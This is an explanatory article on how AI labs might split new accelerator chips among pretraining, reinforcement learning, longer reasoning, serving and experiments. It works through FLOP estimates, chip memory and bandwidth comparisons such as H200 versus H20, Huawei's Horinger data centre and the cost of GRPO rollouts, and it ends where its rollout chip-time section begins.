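# Using new AI chips for inference and reinforcement learning instead of pretraining

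## The uses that compete for a new chip

AI labs train and run their models on accelerators such as Nvidia's H200 and Huawei's Ascend series, which are chips built for the matrix arithmetic that neural networks use. A lab that buys or rents more of these chips has to decide how to divide their time among training a larger model, training its existing model further, letting that model work longer on each question, serving more users, and running researchers' experiments. The choice is hardest when a lab that is short of chips for every use gets a one-off addition, or chip infusion. Chinese labs, for example, are short of chips for both training and serving users.

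### What each use produces

Pretraining is the first stage of training a model. The model, a very large set of numerical weights or parameters, gains broad knowledge and skills by learning to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a huge body of text. The lab pays for pretraining once, but a larger model also costs more than a smaller one for every token it later reads or writes.

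Reinforcement learning (RL) starts from an existing model and has it attempt tasks, such as solving mathematics problems or repairing a program. A checking program or another model scores each complete attempt, called a rollout, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights to make higher-scoring attempts more likely. Here too the lab spends the computing time once and gets a model of the same size that does better on the kind of task it practised. RL is a form of training, but much of its computation is inference (running a model to produce output), because the model has to generate every rollout before it can be scored.

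A model's reasoning chain is the tokens it writes while working on a problem, before its final answer. A longer chain can improve the answer without changing the model's weights, but the lab uses more compute on every question for as long as it keeps the longer setting.

Serving, which is inference for users, costs money each time, but it is the only one of the five uses that brings in money directly. *AI Chip Users Documentation*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power behind AI, gives revenue and gross profit as OpenAI's reason for putting part of its compute into inference. Serving and longer reasoning use the same chips at the same time, so a lab that doubles the tokens in each answer can answer roughly half as many questions.

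Research experiments produce information, mostly about how to do the other four things well. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) include in this category trial runs at various scales, generating synthetic training data, testing ideas before a lab commits to a big run, and training models that are never released. Each experiment is a one-off cost, but a lab runs experiments all year, so in its budget they look much like a recurring cost.

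### The cost of a token

A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as one multiplication or addition. As a rule of thumb, training a dense model, which uses all N of its parameters on every token, takes about 6ND FLOP for D tokens of text, and generating one token with the trained model takes about 2N FLOP.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) introduced the training rule in its now usual form, and *CWM* (2025), a paper on a code-writing model, gives a short derivation. Each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition for every token, so a forward pass, from input to output, takes 2N operations per token in a model with N weights. Inference needs only this pass. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how to change the weights. The backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass because it calculates gradients with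 respect to both the weights and each layer's inputs. Training therefore takes about 2N + 4N = 6N operations per token.

Take a dense model with 70 billion parameters and a training text of 15 trillion tokens. Training takes

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Generating one token takes 2 × (7 × 10¹⁰) = 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP, so a 1,000-token answer takes 1.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. This excludes the prompt, which takes about the same compute per token to process.

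At these figures, the lab in the example would have to generate 45 billion such answers before its inference had used as many operations as its training run. If the model first writes a reasoning chain of 10,000 tokens, each answer takes eleven times as many operations, and the lab reaches the same point after about 4 billion answers. Training is therefore nearly all of the compute a lab uses if it has few users, but not if it has many users and long reasoning chains. OpenAI's training and inference compute were already close some years ago. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* used a public figure from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, of about 100 billion generated tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. Modern models were then trained on roughly 10 trillion tokens, and training on a token takes about three times as much compute as generating one, so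 a training run was equivalent to generating about 30 trillion tokens. Epoch calls this calculation naive because it ignores the mix of models in use and the varying length of users' texts.

An RL run uses compute for both inference and training. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) divides a rollout into one pass over the prompt (prefill) and then a separate pass for each token of the response (decode). The lab then runs an additional forward and backward pass on the rollouts it uses for training.

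Both rules leave out attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the earlier ones. Attention takes more computation per token as the text gets longer. By Kaplan and colleagues' formula, the added computation stays small while the text is much shorter than twelve times the model's width, the number of values the model holds for each token. A 70-billion-parameter model might have a width of 8,192, in which case attention adds about 8% to the computation per token in a text of 8,000 tokens and roughly doubles it at 98,000. Leaving attention out therefore makes little difference for pretraining on short passages, but for very long reasoning chains 2N is only a lower bound on the computation per token.

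Many large models are mixtures of experts, in which a small router network sends each token to a few blocks of weights, called experts, while the other experts stay idle. For these models, N in both rules is the number of parameters active per token. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of Mixtral 8x7B, which has 47 billion parameters but activates 13 billion per token, because the router picks two of the eight experts. Generating a token takes about 26 billion FLOP, compared with 94 billion for a dense model of the full size. (The guide puts 5 billion parameters outside the experts, which would make 15.5 billion active. The two totals fit better with about 1.7 billion outside and 5.7 billion in each expert.) *Hugging Carbon* (2026), which estimates emissions from training, also uses active parameters for N and adds a correction for routing overhead.

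The saving is only in arithmetic. The chips must still hold all 47 billion parameters in memory, and a server processing many tokens together must read nearly all of them. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) calculates that a batch of b tokens uses n × (1 − (1 − 1/s)ᵇ) experts on average, where n is the total number of experts and one in s is active for each token. For Mixtral's eight experts, that is two for a single token and about seven and a half for a batch of ten. The speed at which a chip reads its memory often limits decode more than its arithmetic speed does, so the same number of FLOP can take different amounts of chip time in training and in serving.

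### How labs divide their research compute

Denain and Wu examined how much of a lab's research and development (R&D) compute spending goes to final training runs, which produce the models it releases. They used an older Epoch estimate for OpenAI and the compute spending that two Chinese labs, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. At all three labs, final runs accounted for less than a quarter of the spending.

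| Company | Spending period | R&D compute spending | Share for final training runs | Implied cost of those runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | about $480 million |
| MiniMax | Q4 2024 to Q3 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | about $32 million |
| Z.ai | H2 2024 to H1 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | about $27 million |

For the two Chinese companies the R&D total comes straight from the listing documents. The cost of the final runs is an estimate. Companies pay for a model's development some months before they release it, so Denain and Wu matched each spending period to the models that came out one quarter later. They then turned each model's training FLOP into dollars by dividing by the rate at which a chip really works and multiplying by a rental price:

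cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour.

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak rate that a workload achieves in practice. Denain and Wu assumed an Nvidia H800, which has a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. At 25% utilisation and $2 an hour, training the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier example on that chip would take 7.1 million chip-hours and cost about $14 million. Denain and Wu give ranges of 15% to 35% for pretraining utilisation and $1.50 to $3.00 for the hourly price. Across those ranges, the same run would cost between $7.6 million and $35 million.

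The article carries this uncertainty through to the shares with a Monte Carlo simulation of 50,000 repetitions. Each repetition randomly draws values for utilisation, price and, where a company had not published enough, training FLOP. Every model within a repetition gets the same utilisation and price, because the article assumes these depend more on the market and the period than on the model. Errors therefore do not cancel out across a company's models, and the ranges stay wide. The inputs for RL are even less certain. The article gives RL utilisation as 5% to 20% in the main text but 1% to 10% in the appendix, and the lower range would make the same amount of RL considerably more expensive.

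MiniMax's higher share comes largely from one product, the video model Hailuo 02. Denain and Wu estimate that it cost $18 million to train, with a range of $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo family, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, close to the other two. That figure is a lower bound, because they removed Hailuo from the final runs but could not remove the research behind it from the total. Z.ai's share could be too high, because its R&D figure covers fees to outside compute providers but omits any hardware of its own.

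Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's 2024 compute spending from documents that the company showed to investors in September 2024 and that journalists later saw, with projections for the last quarter. The documents gave $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, the latter spread over "multiple years". Epoch assumed two years and doubled the research figure, for a total of $5 billion. The largest final training run was for GPT-4.5, which Epoch assumed used 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips over 90 to 165 days. For the o-series, OpenAI's first reasoning models, Epoch could only assume that the extra training took between 1% and 30% of the compute used to train the underlying models, which is about as precisely as outsiders knew RL spending in 2024.

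All these shares measure spending, not FLOP. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs. If final runs took 10% of the money at 30% utilisation and everything else ran at 15%, final runs would account for about 18% of the operations. Spending is arguably the better measure for deciding where to put a chip, since a chip sitting idle in a researcher's queue is as unavailable to everyone else as one in use.

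Labs behind the frontier might need fewer experiments because they can copy what has worked for the leaders. MiniMax's ratio fits that idea but Z.ai's does not, and Denain and Wu draw no firm conclusion from three companies. Epoch AI has since cited the same two labs as evidence that labs still need experiments even when they can copy. These companies' past spending does not support forecasts that assume a Chinese lab would put all its new chips into one big training run.

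The split between R&D and serving varies far more than the split within R&D. In Epoch AI's breakdown of company accounts, inference was about 40% of compute spending at Anthropic in 2025, 21% at MiniMax in the first three quarters of that year and 5% at Z.ai in the first half. The Anthropic figure relies on press reports, since Epoch calculated the inference expense from a reported gross margin of 40%. Less than a third of Anthropic's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to serving customers, according to Downing's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). OpenAI's inference share was about a quarter in 2024, based on the investor figures, and about half in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

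Dividing chip use into "training" and "inference" is therefore too coarse. If OpenAI had spread 100 extra chips in proportion to its 2024 spending, 26 would have gone to serving and 74 to R&D. Only 7 of those 74 would have been used for final training runs, including both pretraining and RL. "Inference" is also imprecise because it can mean answering customers' questions or generating longer reasoning chains, RL rollouts or synthetic data for the next model, so readers learn little from a claim that a lab will use its new chips "for inference" unless they know which use is meant.

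### Marginal value and the binding constraint

Past shares describe the average chip. The decision concerns the next one, and the two can differ a good deal. OpenAI's GPT-5 used less compute in its final training run than GPT-4.5 had, while the company's R&D compute spending was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, as Epoch AI noted. Most of the new money plainly went somewhere other than a larger final run. (Epoch expects the following flagship model to reverse this.)

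The marginal value of a chip in a given use is the benefit one more chip adds with everything else held fixed. It usually falls as the use receives more chips. As a hypothetical example, suppose a lab receives 400 chips and can score the benefit of each additional 100 chips in three uses on a common scale.

| Use | First 100 | Second 100 | Third 100 | Fourth 100 | All 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
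| Serving | 10 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 22 |
| RL | 7 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 19 |
| Pretraining | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14 | 14 |

If the lab puts the whole shipment to one use, serving scores highest. But 200 chips nearly clear the queue of waiting users, and a third hundred would add 2 points there, compared with 7 in RL. Giving 200 chips each to serving and RL yields 32 points, more than any single use can. The rule is to place each block where it adds the most, and to stop moving chips when no transfer would raise the total.

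Allocating chips block by block doesn't work for pretraining or other large indivisible projects, which a lab has to compare with the alternatives as a whole. In this example, a pretraining run on fewer than 400 chips would not produce a model better than the existing one, so the first 300 chips are worth nothing without the last 100. If the full run had been worth 40 points, it would have been the right choice, but a lab allocating block by block would have missed it.

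The last compute a lab buys can also cost more than the average. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 to an operating loss of $567 million in the third. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company attributed the loss mainly to compute bought under short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than compute under its multi-year deals. The company also cited $2 billion in non-cash charges for an employee donation programme. A lab in that position has to judge whether the last chips it adds earn back their own high price, since they can lose money even when its chips are profitable on average.

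A new chip sometimes has no marginal value because the lab is short of something else. The binding constraint is the shortage that currently limits a lab's results, and relieving any other shortage changes little. For example, in an RL run on programming tasks, 100 accelerators might generate 8,000 attempts an hour, while the ordinary servers that test the finished code can check only 5,000. The model then learns from 5,000 attempts an hour. Another 100 accelerators would raise the number generated to 16,000 without increasing the number checked. More test servers would immediately increase the number checked, up to 8,000 an hour. At that point the accelerators become the binding constraint, and a new one has value again.

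With that shortage, every value in the table's RL row drops to zero, and the most the lab can gain from its 400 chips falls from 32 points to 22. Enough test servers would recover those 10 points, and they may well cost less than the accelerators that would otherwise sit idle.

Real allocations need real numbers in place of the invented ones. Research experiments are the awkward case, because no rule comparable to 6ND predicts what an experiment will return, and a lab's past spending is the best available guide to how much it should hold back for them. For the other uses the estimates build on one another in this order:

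1. The amount of pretraining, RL and inference that the shipment can carry. Peak FLOP/s alone will mislead here: Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 finding that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw compute capacity grew 2.6-fold.
2. The cost of one RL rollout, and from it the number of rollouts the chips can produce.
3. The improvement those rollouts would bring, set against a larger pretraining run on the same chips.
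4. The improvement from longer reasoning chains, with their cost counted on every question.
5. The value of serving more users, including how soon demand runs out.
6. The binding constraint, which can reduce any of the gains above to nothing.
7. The division of the shipment, made block by block and then checked against any project that only works whole.

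## Converting a chip shipment into capacity for each use

Pretraining, reading a prompt and writing an answer strain different parts of a chip, so a shipment's capacity depends on how it is used. To estimate the capacity for each use, a lab needs to know at least each chip's peak FLOP/s, memory size, memory bandwidth (how fast it can read that memory) and the speed of its links to other chips.

### Chip specifications

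| Chip | Peak 8-bit PFLOP/s | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Links to other chips (GB/s) | Chips in one fast-linked group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 0.296 | 96 | 4.0 | 900 | 8 |
| Nvidia H200 | 1.98 | 141 | 4.8 | 900 | 8 |
| Nvidia GB300 | 5.0 | 288 | 8.0 | 1,800 | 72 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 1.5 | 128 | 3.2 | about 780 | 384 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 1.0 | 144 | 4.0 | 2,000 | 8,192 |

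A PFLOP/s is 10¹⁵ operations a second. The Nvidia rows use the company's own specifications. The GB300 belongs to Blackwell, the generation after the H200's. The 910C's arithmetic rate is calculated from the rating of 0.76 of an Nvidia H100 that Cottier and Bye (2026) use in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*. The 950DT row uses the figures Huawei announced in September 2025, before the chip was in production.

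An H200 has 6.7 times the FLOP/s of an H20 but only 1.2 times its memory bandwidth. Nvidia designed the H20 for China when US export rules capped arithmetic performance, so it reduced the chip's FLOP/s and left most of the memory system unchanged.

Huawei's 950DT performs a third fewer 8-bit operations per second than the older 910C, but it reads memory 25% faster and has much faster links. Counting only FLOP/s would make the change from the 910C to the 950DT look like a loss of capacity. Huawei intends the 950DT for decode and training, and sells the related 950PR for prefill. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead over Huawei in compute per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly threefold in 2026 to ninefold in 2028, which would leave Huawei's chips relatively better suited to decode than to pretraining.

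Peak rates are comparable only at the same numerical precision. On the four chips in the table other than the 950DT, the peak rate for 16-bit arithmetic, which labs have long used for pretraining, is half the 8-bit rate. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) gives 120 EFLOP/s (1.2 × 10²⁰ operations a second) for a Huawei cluster of 15,488 chips. That is 7.7 PFLOP/s per chip, five times the 910C's 8-bit rate, so the figure presumably refers to 4-bit arithmetic.

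### Prefill, decode and batching

Suppose a user sends a prompt of 8,000 tokens to the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier example, and the lab stores each weight in one byte.

During prefill, the chip processes all 8,000 prompt tokens together. It reads each weight from memory once and applies it to every token, so it spends nearly all its time on arithmetic. The prompt requires 8,000 × 1.4 × 10¹¹ = 1.1 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, which takes 0.57 seconds on an H200 and 3.8 seconds on an H20 at their peak 8-bit rates. At every layer, the model also calculates a key and a value for each token, two lists of numbers that let it find and use information from that token when processing later ones. The chip keeps these in memory, in the KV cache, so that it doesn't have to calculate them again.

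Decode then produces the answer one token at a time, because the chip can't start a token until it has finished the previous one. For each token, the chip reads all the weights again, reads the KV cache, calculates the token and adds its key and value to the cache. An H200 needs 14.6 milliseconds to read 70 GB of weights, but only about 0.07 milliseconds at its peak rate to do the arithmetic for one token, so with a single user its arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time.

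Batching puts them to work. The chip decodes the next token for many users at once, so that one reading of the weights serves all of them. SemiAnalysis' *AI Inference Glossary*, from a firm that researches the chip industry, compares this to putting several passengers on one bus. With one-byte weights, a chip spends N ÷ B seconds reading N weights at bandwidth B, and 2Nb ÷ F seconds on the arithmetic for b users at F operations a second. The two times are equal when

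b = F ÷ 2B.

Memory bandwidth limits decode until the batch size reaches 37 on an H20, 206 on an H200 or about 310 on a GB300. Beyond that, arithmetic throughput is the limit.

The formula leaves out the KV cache. Each user has a different cache and the chip has to read them all, so batching doesn't reduce the cache reads per user. The cache for one token takes 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number. For a model with 80 layers and 8 key-value heads of 128 numbers, at two bytes each, that is 0.33 MB per token. A context of 8,000 tokens then takes 2.6 GB, and one of 100,000 tokens takes 33 GB. Long contexts therefore keep decode limited by memory bandwidth even in large batches. They also limit batch size, because all the caches have to fit in memory alongside the weights.

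Larger batches raise total throughput but make each user wait longer for every token. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) gives test results that the benchmarking body MLCommons published in November for Vera Rubin NVL72, Nvidia's successor to Blackwell. With five requests at a time, the system generated 804 tokens a second, or 161 for each user. With 1,536 requests, it generated 48,929 a second, 61 times as many, but each user got only 32. One user in ten also waited more than nine seconds for the first token. Throughput figures should therefore be reported with the speed each user gets. The article recommends measuring goodput, the number of requests per second that finish within every time limit the operator has set.

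Pretraining resembles prefill. Each chip processes thousands of tokens per pass and uses each weight thousands of times each time it reads it from memory, so memory bandwidth rarely limits pretraining, but the links between chips can. All the chips in a run train one set of weights, so after each step they have to add up the changes each chip calculated from its own share of the text, and none can continue until the slowest has finished. A large model also doesn't fit on one chip, so chips holding different parts of a layer exchange intermediate results many times in every pass.

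### Comparing 100,000 H200s with 100,000 H20s

Take a shipment of 100,000 H200s that trains for 90 days, or 7.776 × 10⁶ seconds, at 30% utilisation, which is within Denain and Wu's range for pretraining. Using the 16-bit peak, it delivers

100,000 × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.3 × (7.776 × 10⁶) = 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

The same number of H20s, each with a 16-bit peak of 1.48 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, delivers 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The H200s could complete the 70-billion-parameter training run from the earlier example 36 times, and the H20s five times.

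The decode estimate assumes that each fleet is grouped into servers of eight chips, with one copy of the model per server and 8,000 tokens of context per user. An H200 server has 1,128 GB of memory, which holds 70 GB of weights and the context of 403 users. Reading all of it once takes 29 milliseconds and produces one token for each user, or about 1,720 tokens a second per chip. An H20 server has 768 GB, holds 266 users and reads its memory in 24 milliseconds, for about 1,390 tokens a second per chip. Its arithmetic takes about 16 milliseconds, so bandwidth is still the limit. The H200 fleet could write at most 172 million tokens a second, and the H20 fleet 139 million. Real servers fall well short of these ceilings, but the ratio between them is still useful. An H20 provides 81% of an H200's capacity for this kind of decoding, but only 15% for pretraining.

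Other workloads fall between those two figures. The table applies the same assumptions, with both chips at their peak rates.

| Work | What limits it | H200 output ÷ H20 output |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, or prefill alone | arithmetic | 6.7 |
| Decode for one user | bandwidth | 1.2 |
| Decode in eight-chip servers, 8,000-token contexts | bandwidth | 1.2 |
| Decode on single chips, 8,000-token contexts | bandwidth and memory size | 2.4 |
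| Decode in eight-chip servers, 1,000-token contexts | arithmetic on the H20 | 6.5 |
| 8,000-token prompt and 1,000-token answer | both | 3.9 |
| The same, with 95% of the prompt already cached | mostly bandwidth | 1.5 |

Memory size explains the ratio for single chips. After loading the weights, an H200 has 71 GB left and an H20 has 26 GB, so the H200 can serve nearly three times as many users at once. Spreading the weights over eight chips nearly removes that advantage. With contexts of 1,000 tokens, memory can hold batches of thousands of requests, and the H20 reaches its computing limit long before its memory is full. A lab would seldom run batches that large, because its users would wait too long.

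Reading a long prompt favours the H200 because the work is all arithmetic. Each new token must then be decoded against a longer cache, which narrows the gap between the chips. For an agent, the balance between these effects depends on how much of the prompt the server still holds from the previous turn. An agent's prompt grows over many turns, but most of it stays the same from one turn to the next. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026), a benchmark that replays coding-agent sessions, reports cache hit rates above 95%. At that rate, the H200's lead in the table shrinks from 3.9 to 1.5.

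Such hit rates require enough storage for the caches. According to Nexithon Technologies, the storage company WEKA and the cloud provider Nebius ran 512 coding-agent sessions at a time on one server of eight Blackwell chips, for eight hours per configuration. When the server could keep caches only in the chips' own memory, 60% of its prefill work repeated calculations it had already done. Adding shared flash storage gave 3.7 times as many output tokens per chip-hour. WEKA has an interest in this result because it sells this kind of storage, but the mechanism is real enough that a lab should price some storage before planning to add more accelerators.

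A lab with both kinds of chip can run prefill on its H200s, then pass the KV cache to its H20s for decode. Operators call this disaggregated serving. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* lists it, along with large batches, among the ways Chinese companies have adapted to their chip shortage. It adds transfers between machines, and the SC 2026 conference paper on TaiChi, a serving system that Nexithon Technologies describes, found that keeping both phases on the same chips works better when users need a quick first token and can accept slower output afterward. RL is also closer to the serving rows than to the pretraining row, since it generates its rollouts by decode.

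### The Inference Performance Index

On 9 November 2026, Epoch AI published *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026), which introduced the Inference Performance Index as an alternative to counting FLOP/s. The index also accounts for memory and communication between chips. It models how much of a fixed workload each chip can serve and expresses the result in GB300 equivalents. The comparison includes total throughput, concurrency and the speed of each user's output, because a system can improve any one of them at the expense of the others.

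Li estimates that a GB300 has about 25 times the inference capacity of an H100 for agents, although Nexithon Technologies reports that it has only 2.5 times the 8-bit FLOP/s. A shipment of 100,000 H100s is therefore equivalent to 40,000 GB300s in 8-bit FLOP/s, but only about 4,000 in inference capacity for agents. Capacity also depends on how the chips are grouped, with Blackwell chips in linked groups of 72 having about 1.9 times the capacity per chip of nearly identical chips in groups of eight.

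A GB300 has 2.4 times the bandwidth of an H100 and 3.6 times the memory, and no single specification differs 25-fold. But such modest advantages can multiply, as a simplified calculation shows. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large Chinese mixture-of-experts model, has 1.6 trillion parameters, which take up 800 GB at four bits each. A group of eight H100s has only 640 GB of memory, so the model needs at least two groups, with 50 GB of weights on each chip. In a group of 72 GB300s, each chip holds only 11 GB of weights.

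If every user must get 50 tokens a second, a chip has 20 milliseconds per token. In that time an H100 can read 67 GB, of which 50 GB is weights, leaving 17 GB for users' caches. A GB300 can read 160 GB, including 149 GB of caches, about nine times as much as the H100. At 60 tokens a second it can read 21 times as much cache, and at 67 the H100 has no time left to read any. These figures assume batches large enough to use nearly all the experts, and ignore the time chips spend communicating. Older chips do worst when the model is very large and the speed target is high. A lab that owns H100s or H200s can recover some of the lost capacity by serving a smaller model or accepting slower answers.

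Measurements support this. On AA-AgentPerf, a benchmark that replays recorded coding-agent sessions on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a GB300 sustained 57.5 agents at once and an H200 sustained 1.4, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*. The GB300 ran 41 times as many agents per chip and about 24 times as many per megawatt. NVIDIA, which publicised the result, reports up to 20 times as many per megawatt and partly credits the 72-chip group. SemiAnalysis measured up to 2.83 times as much throughput on GB300s as on GB200s, an earlier Blackwell version with 192 GB of memory, and attributed the gain to the GB300's extra memory.

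The index models one kind of work, so its 25-fold ratio doesn't apply to pretraining, where the 2.5-fold ratio is more accurate, or to chatbots with short contexts and no need for fast responses. For labs whose users mostly run agents, the index comes closer to measuring what they can sell. Li combined the index with chip sales in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* to get the growth rates mentioned earlier. Dividing 4.6 by the 2.6-fold growth in 8-bit compute implies that the average unit of compute could run 1.8 times as many agents as a year before.

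### Huawei's Horinger data centre

The operators of China's largest data centres don't publish what is in them, so outsiders have to estimate the chips first. On 6 November 2026 Epoch AI published a report by Cottier that estimates the chips at Huawei's campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye describe four steps in a condensed version published on 12 November.

1. They bought high-resolution satellite images and counted the cooling units on and around each building. The type, size and number of units show how much heat a building can shed, and so how much power its computers can draw. They left out the North zone, which has too few cooling towers for AI chips. The four remaining buildings can supply 286 megawatts.
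2. They looked for signs of operation. One image shows what seems to be water vapour above a cooling tower, and another has coloured "ghosts" around the fans, which appear when the blades are moving. Three of the four buildings are running, and Cottier and Bye expect the fourth to start in December.
3. They filled the running buildings with the chips Huawei was selling four months before each one opened. That gave about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs.
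4. They converted the chips to H100 equivalents by their arithmetic performance, for a total of 81,000, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

Huawei's Horinger campus has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, which is the largest in the world. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the campus is using 170 megawatts of power. This is lower than its cooling suggests because one building is not yet open and only about 76% of the racks are occupied.

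An H100 has 80 GB of memory and reads it at 3.35 TB/s. Horinger's 105,000 910Cs equal 80,000 H100s in arithmetic, the measure to use for pretraining. They equal 100,000 in bandwidth, the measure for decoding, and 168,000 in memory size, the measure for storing long contexts. If Colossus 2 held only GB300s, its 14-fold lead over Horinger in arithmetic would be an 11-fold lead in bandwidth. Its lead in serving agents could be larger or smaller than either, depending on how well Huawei's links and software perform.

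The chip count is even more uncertain, since the top of its confidence interval is nearly four times the bottom, whereas choosing between arithmetic and memory as the index changes the total by a factor of two. For a site known only from overhead images, a better chip count would therefore help more than a better index. A lab with its own delivery note already knows how many chips it has, so it would gain more from a better index.

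A count in H100 equivalents can miss gains in decoding speed, as the planned expansion shows. The next building is due in early 2028 and will have room for 100,000 Ascend 950-series chips. Epoch AI expects it to add 37,000 H100 equivalents at 76% occupancy. That is about half an H100 per chip, compared with 0.76 for the older 910C, but on Huawei's announced figures each 950-series chip would decode faster than a 910C.

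### Checks on the estimate

A chip's specifications don't show whether its software works. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable, full of bugs and badly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will still prefer Western chips for training when they can get them. SemiAnalysis attributed a delay in training one DeepSeek model to the use of Huawei chips. A capacity estimate can account for software problems by assuming lower utilisation. At 30% utilisation, 100,000 910Cs would deliver 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, not far below the H200s. At 15%, they would deliver half as much.

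There is little evidence on how well Ascend chips perform in training. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* found only one notable lab, Zhipu (now Z.ai), that names them in its training documents, and found no indication of the training hardware for at least 40% of the top models. Undisclosed training runs on Ascend chips may include successes as well as failures. The food-delivery company Meituan says it trained a one-trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic accelerators, and Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that is plausible. A lab should use the utilisation measured in its own trial runs, or a wide range if it has no such runs.

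**Power.** Horinger has 170 megawatts for 113,000 chips, or 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including the rest of the computing equipment. An eight-chip H200 server draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so 100,000 H200s need about 130 megawatts before cooling. Each of Horinger's operating buildings uses between 42 and 83 megawatts, so the shipment would fill two or three of them. Epoch AI estimates about two years from the start of work on a building's shell to full operation, and three months to install servers in a finished building. Chips add no capacity until the building is ready, so the 90 days in the example should start when the power is turned on.

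**Cluster size.** *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the largest AI supercomputers already had more than 100,000 chips, so companies have built clusters as large as the one in the example. But a shipment to a country rarely goes to one lab. Horinger probably serves many customers, so none of them could use all 81,000 H100 equivalents for a training run. Chips also have to work together in groups. If the model needs sixteen chips, a server with eight can't run it alone, however much spare FLOP/s it has.

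**Location.** Serving can be split across distant sites because each request needs only the group of chips that holds one copy of the model. Ten sites of 10,000 chips can therefore serve about as many users as one site of 100,000. The main complication is the KV cache. An agent's next turn has to return to the site that stored its context, or else the new site has to receive the cache from the old one or repeat the prefill. SemiAnalysis lists the cache's size, routing and transfer among the factors that determine performance in agent sessions.

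Pretraining is hard to split between distant sites. If the 100,000 H200s train the 70-billion-parameter model on 16 million tokens per step at 30% utilisation, the arithmetic for each step takes 0.23 seconds. The changes to the weights take up 140 GB at two bytes per weight, and sending them once over a 100-gigabit line between two sites takes 11 seconds, about fifty times as long. The lab can lease more lines, or let the sites work separately for many steps before they exchange results, which complicates the training. Unless the lab has tested such an arrangement, it should count every chip towards serving but only those at its largest connected site towards a pretraining run.

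## Costing reinforcement learning rollouts

Pretraining uses existing text, so its cost depends on model size, the amount of text and chip utilisation. In RL, the model must first generate the text it trains on, so the cost also depends on how long the rollouts are, how efficiently the chips generate them, and how many of them provide a useful training signal.

### One step of GRPO

A common method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese lab DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The lab still uses it, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), its technical report on the V4 models. One step has six parts:

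1. Draw a batch of tasks that a program or another model can score.
2. Generate a group of rollouts for each task.
3. Score every rollout, for example by checking its answer against the known one or by running tests on its code.
4. Compare each score with the average for its group.
5. Update the weights to make the better rollouts in each group more likely and the worse ones less likely.
6. Send the new weights to the machines that generate rollouts.

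Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used 48 mathematics problems and 16 rollouts for each, or 768 rollouts per step. They calculate the relative score of rollout i as

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) ÷ standard deviation,

where rᵢ is the rollout's own score, and the mean and standard deviation are those of its group.

Suppose one rollout in a group of four is correct and scores 1, and the other three score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The correct rollout gets (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = +1.73, and each of the others gets −0.58. If two of the four had been correct, each correct rollout would get +1 and each incorrect one −1.

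If all four are correct, or all four are wrong, every relative score is zero. The group then teaches the model nothing, although it cost as much to generate as any other. For a task that the model solves with probability p, a group of G rollouts contains both successes and failures with probability

1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ.

At a success rate of 50%, a group of eight is almost always useful. At 5%, only 34% of groups are, so the lab runs about 24 rollouts for every useful group of eight. It can avoid much of this extra work by measuring success rates in advance and leaving out tasks that are too easy or too hard, but the measuring also takes chip time. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of the energy used to develop the open Olmo 3 models, reports about 4.9 million GPU-hours of data-generation work, including such filtering.

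### The chip time of a rollout

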